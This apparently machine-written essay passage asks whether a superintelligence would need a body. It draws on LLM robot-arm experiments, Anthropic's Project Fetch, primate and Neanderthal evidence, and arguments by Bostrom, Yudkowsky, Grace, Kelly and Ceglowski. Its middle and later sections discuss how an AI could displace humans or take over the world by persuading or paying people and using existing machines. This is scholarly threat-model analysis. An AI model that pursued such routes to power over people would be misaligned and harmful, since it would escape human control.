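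But there is also evidence that reasoning and physical skill improve together. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in only 0.88 per cent of attempts under the same conditions. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by giving them control of a real pair of robot arms. The models had 40 actions to complete each of six tasks, such as stacking bowls, putting a cap on a pen and standing up bottles. Newer models generally did better, and the best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The best models averaged 45 to 48 per cent of the available marks, so their scores can double only once more. The marking was also done from video by Astra, one of the models tested.

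The models earned those marks mostly for partial progress and rarely finished a task. The strongest ones usually identified the right next step but ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as squeezing the pen's curved cap so that it shot out of reach. In 180 attempts at the bottle task, the models stood up one bottle six times and never stood up two. The researchers had put the bottles awkwardly far from the robot, a problem a person would have solved by leaning forward.

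Language models that reason better also tend to be better at moving robot arms, a pattern a little like the correlations between human test scores. But these skills may improve together without depending on each other, because newer models have more computing power, more training of every kind, and better vision.

Larchenko and his colleagues found that practice can make up for some of Astra's clumsiness. They let it rehearse tasks in the simulator, where it could save the scene, retry difficult movements and compare its attempts with human demonstrations. It wrote down what worked, and a copy of it then used those notes in the contest. On 14 tasks its average score, counting partial success, was 0.639 out of 1, against 0.108 for the team's trained program. A large gap was to be expected, because the team had picked tasks on which Astra had already done better in trials or the trained program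 had scored almost nothing. A typical run took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. The simulator paused whenever Astra was thinking, which would be impossible with real objects such as a pan of hot oil.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports 50 runs in which the two kinds of program divided the work. π0.5 supplied 85.6 per cent of the control steps, while Astra supervised and generated or corrected the rest.

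### Data, trials and hands

A shortage of data explains the weakness of robot hands better than evolution does. Language models learn from text that people had already written for other purposes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person reading 250 words a minute would need around 750 million hours to read that much. The BEHAVIOR contest provides about 1,950 hours of demonstrations, and people had to steer a robot through all of them. Robot programs may learn more from an hour of movement than language models do from an hour's worth of reading, and they also learn from other collections, but nobody has recorded people's hands at work on anything like the scale of written text.

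Engineers can make up for missing data by letting a program practise. They usually train running robots in simulation, where thousands of copies can fall over without damage. Simulation works well for a foot on a hard floor, but cloth, liquids and fingertips are much harder to simulate accurately. Leet and his colleagues add that real arms sag and real cameras drift out of alignment, which simulations may not reproduce.

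Trials on real robots are slow and can damage equipment, whereas a language model can discard a bad proof and start again. Even in simulation, Larchenko's team needed about 20 hours and $300 to test 100 tasks ten times each. When Zhang's team moved from the simulator to real arms, they stopped after 33 recorded trials because Astra's commands repeatedly caused unsafe movements that damaged the equipment.

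Hands are a further problem because most robots have little sense of touch. Leet's robot had to lift bowls by pinching their thin sides, and its gripper gave the same reading for a successful pinch as for closing on empty air. The better models learned to check their grip by trying to lift the bowl, while some of the weaker models let go of bowls they were already holding. Astra had a similar handicap in Larchenko's simulator, where no sensor reported contact or force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that robots will not learn skilled handling from videos of people, because a video doesn't record what the fingers feel.

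Batteries limit what robots can do between charges. TianYi 2.0, a wheeled robot that competed in the household events in Beijing, runs for a little more than two hours, according to Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026). That is long enough to tidy a living room but not to work a shift without recharging or changing the battery. The organisers also gave half weight in the scoring to any run in which a person had to intervene, so they evidently expected some robots to need help.

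These causes make robots clumsy regardless of how well their programs reason, although a more intelligent program might find ways around them sooner.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much the company's language model, Claude, could help people with no background in robotics. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers into two teams of four. Each team had to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet.

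The researchers first drove the robot dogs with the manufacturer's controller, to learn how the hardware behaved. They then had to connect their own computers to the dogs' cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and write a program to steer them. Finally, they had to program the dogs to find and fetch a ball without anybody steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The other team believed some incorrect claims online, rejected the easiest method, and made no progress until the organisers gave it a hint. Once connected, though, it wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude.

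Neither team got its robot dog to fetch the ball by itself. The dog that Claude's team programmed could find the ball and push it around, though at first it had trouble seeing a green ball on green artificial grass. Earlier in the day, the team had told the dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser caught it just in time.

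Anthropic tested its own product on its own staff, and two teams on one day are a very small sample. The staff worked with Claude every day, so the team without it may have been slower than people who had never relied on it.

A follow-up, also titled *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), removed most of the human help. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first instruction and approved each step, and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the rest. The model took under 10 minutes to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. In August 2025, the best Claude model could not connect to the robot on its own.

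Opus 4.7 still didn't fetch the ball. It moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. People using a handheld controller had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and correcting their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that succeeded, so the dog's body was good enough for the task.

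Claude was about 19 times as fast as the better human team at finding out how a device works and writing software for it, which is almost entirely mental work. The dog's legs and balance came from its manufacturer, so Claude gained physical capability without any physical trait of its own. Ilie and his colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and they attribute the progress to general improvements in the models. If they are right, a better mind can have more physical capability as a result, as long as somebody else has already built a suitable body.

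### Whether intelligence needs a body

The objection that thinking depends on a body comes from a family of views called embodied cognition. Its supporters think it was a mistake to build the mind separately from the body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus defended an early version in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people handle everyday situations with bodily skills and a sense of what matters to them, which no programmer can write down as a list of rules.

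Brooks made a related engineering argument in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), where he proposed starting with simple machines that sense and act, then adding abilities one layer at a time. Such a robot needs no detailed internal description of a room, because it can look at the room. Brooks also doubts that progress in one ability brings the others with it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote his complaint that people who worry about AI confuse real advances in "a particular aspect of AI" with the far harder task of building a sentient being with a will.

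Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is the best-known current sceptic about learning from text. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through her eyes as the largest language models get from text. He wants AI systems to learn from video and other sensory data so they can predict what will happen next and what their actions would change.

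People who say that intelligence needs a body may mean that it needs one to develop, to operate, or to be humanlike. Language models are a test of each claim because they have no bodies in the ordinary sense.

Astra learned to solve research-level mathematics problems without developing in a body of its own, so not every intelligent system has to develop in one. A defender of embodied cognition can reply that Astra learned from the writings of people who did have bodies, and who recorded what they had seen and done. This reply is fair, but it implies that one creature can learn from experience another has collected. LeCun could also answer that mathematics is unusually easy to capture in symbols, and that intelligence includes understanding the physical world. The robot experiments give him some support, since Astra failed in 96 per cent of its attempts to pour liquid into a cup. However,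 Zhang and his colleagues caution that such failures may come from poor vision or an awkward way of controlling the arms as well as from missing physical knowledge.

Dreyfus was largely right that programmers could not write down human know-how as rules, and the most successful AI systems today learn from examples instead. But most of those examples were digital text and pictures, and he did not expect a machine to become so capable without a body.

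The claim that intelligence needs a body to operate is harder to defend, because a language model can check a proof without moving. Counting the data centre as its body would give every computer a body, and the claim would no longer exclude anything. For physical tasks the claim is true but trivial, since a task such as lifting a cup requires something that can touch the cup.

It is more plausible that intelligence needs a body to be humanlike. Hunger, tiredness and the fear of falling influence how people think, and a system that has only read about them may misunderstand us in ways that are hard to predict. But a superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, doesn't have to be humanlike, so it could design an excellent water pump even if it understood thirst poorly.

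Even if all these claims were true, a superintelligence would need a body, but that body would not have to be strong, fast or tough. Brooks's early robots were small and walked like insects. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, may never walk, but they usually develop normal intelligence. The four-year-old in LeCun's example is slower and weaker than almost any adult.

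## The argument that intelligence is the trait that decides

Humans are weaker than gorillas and slower than lions, yet humans decide how much land gorillas and lions have to live on. Defenders of the singularity forecasts draw a lesson from this about humanity's own successor. They think a superintelligence could displace us with a feeble body, or with none, because we came to dominate other animals without being stronger or faster than they were. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

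1. Humans came to dominate animals that are stronger, faster and better armed.
2. What set humans apart from those animals was cognitive.
3. Cognition gave humans, through technology, the physical powers their bodies lacked.
4. So a being that exceeded humans in cognition could displace them without exceeding them in body.

If the argument works, it answers the complaint that forecasters rank intelligence first out of vanity. Intelligence would deserve first place because superior intelligence is enough, given time and ordinary means, for one population to displace another. Most of the criticism concerns premise 2.

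### Gorillas and Squishy Things

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) writes that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, "but we have cleverer brains". He thinks a modest advantage in general intelligence led us to develop language, technology and complex social organisation, and that the advantage grew as each generation built on the work of the last. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom expects our fate would depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way.

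The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to a species more intelligent than their own. A Taipei Times commentary on AI (2024) describes that species as "physically inferior, but intellectually superior". The comparison isn't exact, because the gorillas' ancestors did not design us. We are designing AI, and Bostrom counts that as our one advantage.

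Gorillas have lost control over their future, but they still exist. Mountain gorillas declined to a few hundred in the twentieth century and have since recovered to a little over 1,000. People were largely responsible for both changes. The comparison therefore supports a forecast that humans would lose control to a superintelligence, but it leaves open whether they would also die out.

In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes human evolution from the other animals' point of view. Five million years ago, he writes, the ruling predators had teeth and claws, and their prey had shells, horns and poison. Whenever one species evolved a defence, another evolved a way round it, and no species had an ultimate weapon. Then our ancestors, whom he calls the "Squishy Things", appeared with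 no armour, claws or venom.

An observer who listed what the Squishy Things' bodies could do would have ruled out nearly everything their descendants did. Cutting stone takes steel, and they could neither excrete steel nor get hot enough to melt it. The idea that they might one day alter DNA would have seemed even sillier, because their fingers were far too big. Yudkowsky then asks why anyone thinks an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet unless a programmer builds it a robot body.

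Yudkowsky's "The Power of Intelligence" makes a good case that a creature's bodily abilities are a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Its case that intelligence alone made the difference is weaker. Our ancestors, whom it calls the Squishy Things, had fingers, and even weak fingers are a great help in making the first tool. They also took millions of years. An AI would be worse off than they were in having no fingers, but much better off in starting in a world that already has steelworks and people with hands whom it could reach over the internet.

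Yudkowsky also answers the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that guns did not grow on trees. He is right about populations over long periods, because a population that can invent guns will eventually have them. But a clever man facing a stupid man with a gun is still in trouble, so we can't use the argument to predict the result of one encounter.

### Toddlers and apes

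If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, human children should do better than apes at mental tasks of every kind. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this idea against the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from other people, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other distinctively human abilities.

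The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Africa, and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but had not yet been to school. An experimenter tested each participant individually for three to five hours in total over several days. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it changed places, choosing the larger of two quantities, and using a stick to pull in an out-of-reach reward. The social tasks included copying a solution, following somebody's gaze, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

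These are some of the results, as percentages of correct responses:

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, and the chimpanzees were far better with the stick, though each participant had only one try at it. The children were about twice as successful as the apes at the social tasks. The gap was widest in learning by watching. After the experimenter demonstrated how to solve a problem that wasn't obvious, most of the children solved it and very few of the apes did. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports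 similar results for bonobos.

These scores count against the idea that humans start life with more of every mental ability. But the children did better than the apes at three of the four tasks about cause and effect, such as using a noise to find a reward. Herrmann and her colleagues therefore allow that the special human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which may have helped the children, although the children were shyer than the apes.

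The participants were toddlers, and an adult engineer would easily beat a chimpanzee at arithmetic. According to the cultural hypothesis, this is because she has spent decades learning from other people. Learning from people is still something a brain does, so premise 2 still holds, but "cognitive" then means something rather different from being good at solving problems alone.

### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

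In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes humans' success to cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent. He imagines dropping fifty office colleagues and fifty capuchin monkeys into a central African forest without equipment, then returning after two years to count the survivors. He would bet on the monkeys because the humans, despite their much larger brains, wouldn't know which plants are safe to eat or how to make a bow.

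Lost explorers have carried out versions of this experiment by accident. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern with hard spore cases. After relations soured, the explorers gathered and ground their own nardoo. They ate several pounds of it a day but kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that reduced the danger, such as mixing the flour with plenty of water. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him until a rescue party arrived.

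The explorers were intelligent enough, and they had the strongest possible motive to solve the problem. The Yandruwandha didn't need to know about vitamins because they had inherited a procedure that worked. But the case doesn't prove that intelligence was useless. A more observant explorer might have noticed that the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo differently, and copied them. The explorers also had little time to discover anything, since they were hungry for only a few weeks.

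Bostrom gives figures for economic growth that show how much can change while brains stay the same. By 5000 BC, he writes, humanity needed about two centuries to increase its productive capacity by enough to support another million people at subsistence level. The world economy now grows by that amount every ninety minutes, which is more than a million times as fast:

$$\frac{200 \text{ years} \times 8{,}766 \text{ hours per year}}{1.5 \text{ hours}} \approx 1.2 \text{ million}$$

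Human brains have hardly changed in those 7,000 years, so the growth must have come from larger populations and from what people knew, built and organised. Bostrom largely agrees, and says that ideas spread more easily in dense populations, where some people could also specialise. He and Henrich disagree mainly about which causes mattered most. Bostrom calls the earlier changes in the brain crucial because they made it possible to accumulate knowledge.

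In his 1998 comments on Vinge's singularity essay, the economist Robin Hanson gave most of the credit to language. He argued that animals have impressive skills but little ability to think abstractly or tell others what they have learned. Humans combine many skills with a general language, so an improvement in farming or toolmaking can spread quickly from one group to another.

Hanson's account weakens the inference from the premises to the conclusion. If humans have crossed a threshold that apes have not, a machine would be on the same side of it as us. Vinge had written that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish don't understand us because they seem unable to grasp anything abstract, whereas people can already understand a good deal about minds unlike their own. A machine might therefore be far ahead of us without its lead resembling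 our lead over gorillas.

But the importance of culture doesn't necessarily favour humans over machines. A program trained on human writing acquires a large share of what people have accumulated, without needing twenty years to grow up. It would still lack whatever nobody had written down. For example, a program trained on every book in Melbourne in 1861 probably could not have explained how to prepare nardoo any better than Burke could.

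### Hands, throwing and running

Other explanations of human success start with the body. Bostrom himself lists upright posture and opposable thumbs alongside the changes in the brain. Walking upright freed our ancestors' hands millions of years before their brains grew much larger.

Humans also throw much better than any other animal. A chimpanzee has more powerful muscles than we do, but a good twelve-year-old baseball pitcher throws about three times as fast. Neil Roach and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2013 that the human shoulder stores elastic energy as the arm swings back and releases it as the arm comes forward. A thrown rock lets a weak animal injure a dangerous one from beyond the reach of its claws.

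Long-distance running is another human strength. Dennis Bramble and Daniel Lieberman argued in 2004 that it shaped much of the human body, including the springy tendons in our legs and our ability to sweat over most of our skin. Many mammals cool themselves by panting, which they can't do effectively at a gallop. Hunters in several parts of the world have chased antelopes through the heat of the day until the animals collapsed.

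Our ancestors had superior dexterity, aim and endurance. "Physically inferior" describes them well only if we judge bodies by brute strength, top speed and natural weapons. Premise 1 mentions only those traits, so it remains true, but it leaves out the physical traits in which humans excelled.

These strengths were not enough by themselves either. Apes have grasping hands, and horses sweat and can run a long way, but neither dominates other animals. Hunters who chase an antelope often lose sight of it and have to work out from its tracks where it went, so endurance is more useful to an animal that can reason about them. The growth since 5000 BC is also as hard to explain by these strengths as by individual brains, because our throwing arms haven't improved in that time.

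Large brains were not enough for whales to develop industry. The sperm whale has the largest brain of any animal, about five times as heavy as ours, but it has no hands and lives in water, where it can't light a fire. Ravens do about as well as great apes on Herrmann's battery of cognitive tests, so that level of intelligence doesn't require hands, but no animal without hands has developed industry.

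Most likely, humans needed both a particular mind and a suitable body, and the two evolved together. This weakens the claim that cognition alone set us apart, but it is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would need a superior body. Hands could have been essential for the first toolmakers without being essential for a newcomer to a world full of tools. A superintelligence without hands would have to get somebody else to do physical work for it, and it might fail, but ordinary human hands would be strong enough.

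### The Neanderthals

Modern humans once competed with Neanderthals, a stockier and stronger people whose brains were on average at least as large as ours. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans had reached Europe by 45,000 years ago at the latest, so the two populations shared the continent for thousands of years. They also had children together, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa still have 1 or 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA.

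The Neanderthals were stronger than modern humans and died out, as the argument's defenders would expect. But they also had large brains, so brain size can't be the trait that decides. A defender can answer that brains of the same size may work differently. Our braincases are rounder than theirs, and geneticists have found some differences in genes that may affect how the brain grows. Nobody knows what these differences meant for the way Neanderthals thought.

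Neanderthals used fire and made glue from birch bark. About 176,000 years ago, some of them built rings out of broken stalagmites deep inside the cave of Bruniquel in France. Their tools and ornaments were generally less varied than those of the modern humans who replaced them, but researchers have found no clear measure of intelligence that separates the two groups. Anyone who infers that modern humans were more intelligent because they replaced the Neanderthals can't then use that replacement as evidence that the more intelligent population wins.

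Modern humans did not always win, either. Some lived in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but they seem to have died out or withdrawn, and Neanderthals were living in the region some 60,000 years ago. If modern humans had a decisive inborn advantage, it didn't help them much then. Perhaps they succeeded later because they had better tools or larger numbers, or because the climate had changed.

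Population size may explain much of why the Neanderthals disappeared. They lived in small, scattered groups, and the genome of one woman from Siberia shows that her parents were as closely related as half-siblings. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of between 50 and 5,000 people, without any modern humans. They found that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and runs of bad luck might have been enough to drive the Neanderthals to extinction, even if they had been our mental equals. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman had shown in 2017 that repeated migration from a larger African population could have replaced the Neanderthals even if neither group had any advantage.

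Such models show what could have happened, and they don't rule out a mental advantage. Defenders of the argument can also suggest that there were more modern humans in the first place because they cooperated or planned better, and they may be right. We can be confident only that greater strength was not enough to save the Neanderthals. There isn't yet enough evidence to know whether greater intelligence defeated them.

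### Reasoning skill and getting one's way

*Playing Taboo with Intelligence*, a chapter of an online book about the intelligence explosion, adopts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It adds that this is the "kind of intelligence that let humans dominate all other species". Critics regard this kind of reasoning as equivocation, the use of one word in two senses as if they were the same.

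In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), the philosopher Magnus Vinding distinguishes two senses of "intelligence" in reply to a discussion of the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. The word can mean cognitive abilities such as reasoning and memory, or the ability to achieve goals. In the second sense, it is hardly surprising that intelligence decides who dominates, since a population that can achieve its goals against all opposition will get its way. This explains as little as saying that a football team won the league because of its ability to win matches.

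In the first sense, the claim could be false, and Vinding thinks it mostly is. He writes that a "competent head on a body without legs or arms" would not escape from a lion, though it could think of many things that would be useful to have. He attributes human success to a set of tools that includes upright walking, vocal cords, skilful hands and a brain that can acquire culture.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that much of the literature on superintelligence uses "intelligence" imprecisely. Ancient and modern humans differ little in biology, but modern humans have vastly more power because of better knowledge and technology. In their view, people can also use AI to increase their own power, so more capable AI need not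 leave humans behind.

The objection succeeds against anyone who switches between the two senses, but Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't make intelligence decisive by definition. A brilliant prisoner in chains still counts as brilliant by their measure, even though she loses. The measure also leaves out the body, so if hands gave humans their advantage over lions, humans did not win by being more intelligent in this sense. The sentence in *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* is therefore a claim about history that needs evidence.

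Yudkowsky uses the word "intelligence" in yet another way, to cover more or less everything useful that a brain does, including persuasion and learning from others, and not just skill at something like chess. When people say that professional success takes more than intelligence, he replies that charisma comes from the brain too. This definition makes it more plausible that intelligence made humans dominant. The claim is still not trivial, because the definition excludes physical traits such as hands and sweat glands. But the argument would then apply only to an AI that surpassed us in all these abilities, and not to one that was superb at mathematics but unable to win anyone's trust.

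Vinding makes a related point about John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century. Von Neumann reportedly urged an immediate nuclear attack, saying that if others wanted to bomb tomorrow, he would rather bomb today. Vinding doubts that putting him in charge would have been a good way to take over the world. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to be similarly uneven, with superhuman abilities in some areas and subhuman performance in others. Bostrom can reply that his definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, including social skills, but then his conclusion applies only to systems that meet that standard.

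The best reply to Vinding came from one of the people he was answering, who asked whether lions would beat humans in a world full of tools made for lions. Vinding thought they might well, for instance if they wore powerful armour. But someone else would have to design the armour and put it on them. The other person's point was that cognitive ability lets its owner make the most of whatever in the environment can serve as a tool. Humans can switch tools when conditions change, which is a reason to treat the mind as more than just another item on Vinding's list. It doesn't show that the mind could have done without the other items.

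### How large the advantage would be

Katja Grace, a researcher who has long studied AI forecasts, doubts that a modest lead in intelligence would give a machine much power. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace attributes Bob's power to the intelligence of all the people who lived between them, and to banks and communications that let millions of strangers cooperate. She adds that a genius today lives much like anyone else because both buy the same technology.

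She concludes that forecasters often confuse what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. We should expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than one person to make a large contribution to such a project, but not to build a better weapon alone.

Grace also points out that the more intelligent party often fails to take control. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She cites estimates that an American with an IQ of 130 earns between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, which is an advantage but does not give them control over others. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and Grace knows of no reason to think that a lead in intelligence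 must eventually outweigh a lead in all of these.

The elephants are her weakest example. Elephants and gnats hardly compete, and elephants can't pass on inventions, so they lack what Henrich and Hanson think made human intelligence so powerful. The earnings are better evidence, but a defender may say that people are too similar for their differences to tell us much. Grace answers with chess, where she puts the best and worst human players about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale. The scale predicts a player's average score per game from her lead of $D$ points, with 1 for a win and a half for a draw:

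$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

In chess, a rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 2,000 points gives 0.99999, so people differ enormously in at least one mental skill. But the rules of chess exclude every other resource, including money. In business, a rich company can hire people cleverer than its owner. A better mind may therefore win almost every time in a contest of pure thinking but much less often in business or war.

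Grace also questions how much headroom tasks have, meaning room for improvement above human performance. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult. A brilliant designer can't make a fork twice as good, because forks already do nearly everything people want from them. Weather is chaotic, so even a superb forecaster may not be able to predict it much further ahead than we do. Grace guesses that many important tasks have a lot of headroom, but she considers the question open.

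*Plenty of Room Above Us*, another chapter of the online book, gives reasons to think the human level of intelligence is far below the limit. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and a machine can send them about four million times as fast. A human brain has to fit inside a skull that can pass through the birth canal, while a computer can fill a building. These are good reasons to expect machines to think faster and on a larger scale than people, but they don't show how much more a faster thinker could get done. That depends on the task, and many tasks also require experiments and physical work.

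The most effective reply to Grace accepts her account of human success and applies it to machines. If humans are powerful because they share knowledge and cooperate, machines may do both better. A commenter on her essay pointed out that an AI can work with copies of itself, and that two AIs should beat a human working with an AI if the AI is the better partner. Grace had already largely conceded this. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, and she thinks that systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over the world.

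That reply also changes the forecast from a single isolated genius displacing us to a large population of cooperating systems with access to human knowledge doing so. Those systems would also need something like the opportunities that society gives people. Grace notes that AI systems may have no right to own property or vote, and that their owners may keep whatever they earn. People may also hesitate to give important work to a system whose aims they can't check, even if it does the work well.

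Grace compares AI systems with corporations, which pursue goals and already do things no individual could do. The same argument seems to imply that corporations will take over the world, yet most people don't regard them as a threat to human existence. One reason may be that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order or report it to a newspaper. A company staffed by AI systems might lack that restraint, though it would still need electricity and someone to maintain its building.

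## How thinking produces physical effects

A superintelligence in a data centre might work out exactly how to repair a bridge, but it couldn't do the repair itself. Its main ways to affect the physical world would be persuading people, paying them, operating existing machines, and designing better ones. Several critics doubt that superior thinking would make these methods quick or reliable.

### The day after the first superintelligence

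Kevin Kelly named the best-known of these doubts in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium. Thinkism is the belief that thinking alone can solve problems, without experiments or physical work. Kelly imagines that somebody recognises a smarter-than-human AI on the web on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He predicts that "not much" would happen the next day.

He contrasts this with a forecast he quotes from believers in the singularity, in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and soon learns to design artificial proteins. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers the parts of a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

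Kelly thinks this forecast confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the literature, because it doesn't contain enough data. Researchers have to experiment on living things, and the results take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer may simulate a cell faster than a real cell lives, but somebody has to check the simulation against real cells. Kelly (2017) returned to the point in a list of five assumptions for which he sees no evidence, the fifth of which is that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

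Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, and a little arithmetic shows how waiting limits the gain. Suppose a project spends a fraction $w$ of its time waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking. If a machine thinks $s$ times as fast as people do, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w + \frac{1-w}{s}}$$

If waiting takes up half of a project's time, a machine that thinks a million times as fast will only about double the project's speed, and if waiting takes up a tenth, the machine can speed the project up at most tenfold.

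In a 1998 comment on Vinge's singularity essay, the philosopher Max More said he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence could change the world drastically only with "plenty of money and the cooperation of others". It would have to work with people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than itself, and mostly at their pace. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

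Kelly and More both dispute how quickly a superintelligence could transform the world. If they are right, it could not do so in a week, but it might still displace humans over several decades. Their doubts therefore weaken forecasts of a sudden singularity more than they weaken the claim that superior intelligence eventually prevails.

### Hawking's cat and the Australian emus

Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer and essayist, doubts that being far more intelligent than a pet guarantees control over it. In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk he gave in Zagreb in 2016, he imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could predict the cat's behaviour and think of ways to tempt it, but he couldn't make it go in if it didn't want to. Ceglowski considers the comparison fair because an AI on a server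 would have no body and would have to persuade people to do what it wanted.

He then replaces Hawking with Albert Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein could grab the cat, but his intelligence wouldn't help him in the struggle, and the cat might do well against him. In Ceglowski's last example, the Australian army tried to help farmers in the 1930s by killing emus with machine guns. The birds scattered, and the army gave up.

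These stories are partly jokes, and they leave out how people usually solve such problems. Millions of cats travel to the vet in carriers every year, including some with frail owners. The real Hawking had nurses and colleagues to help him, and a telephone. The army sent an officer and two soldiers with two machine guns to fight the emus. In 1934, hunters claimed 57,034 bounties on emus in six months. Farmers also built fences. Emus are still common in Australia, but bounties and fences worked much better than the army did.

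Also, unlike the cat, the people an AI would deal with have language. Ceglowski anticipates this reply, arguing that if the gap in intelligence were big enough, an AI might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. That was a reasonable worry in 2016, but AI systems have since learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and experiments have shown that they can influence people.

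### Anissimov's reply to Kelly

Michael Anissimov, the former media director of the Singularity Institute, answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He asks how much data a mind needs to reach a given conclusion and whether researchers could run experiments faster.

Anissimov argues that people have often had everything they needed for an invention and failed to put it together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. In about 100 BC, somebody built the Antikythera mechanism, a device with about thirty bronze gears that showed the positions of the sun, moon and planets. More than 1,400 years passed before anyone made gearing of similar complexity. A better mind might have spotted such opportunities sooner. Anissimov admits that a lack of ingenuity may not fully explain the delay with gears, since developing them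 further may have required a larger or more stable society.

He also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits. He suggests that scientific breakthroughs might also need less data than we think. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, so 168 bits were enough to pick him out from the faces they remembered. They would have learned very little about a stranger from a picture that small.

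Protein research offers some support to both Anissimov and Kelly. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins, which often take months to determine in a laboratory. It extracted new knowledge from old data, as Anissimov would expect. But the data included about 170,000 protein structures that researchers had determined by experiment over half a century, so Kelly could reply that AlphaFold still depended on slow experiments.

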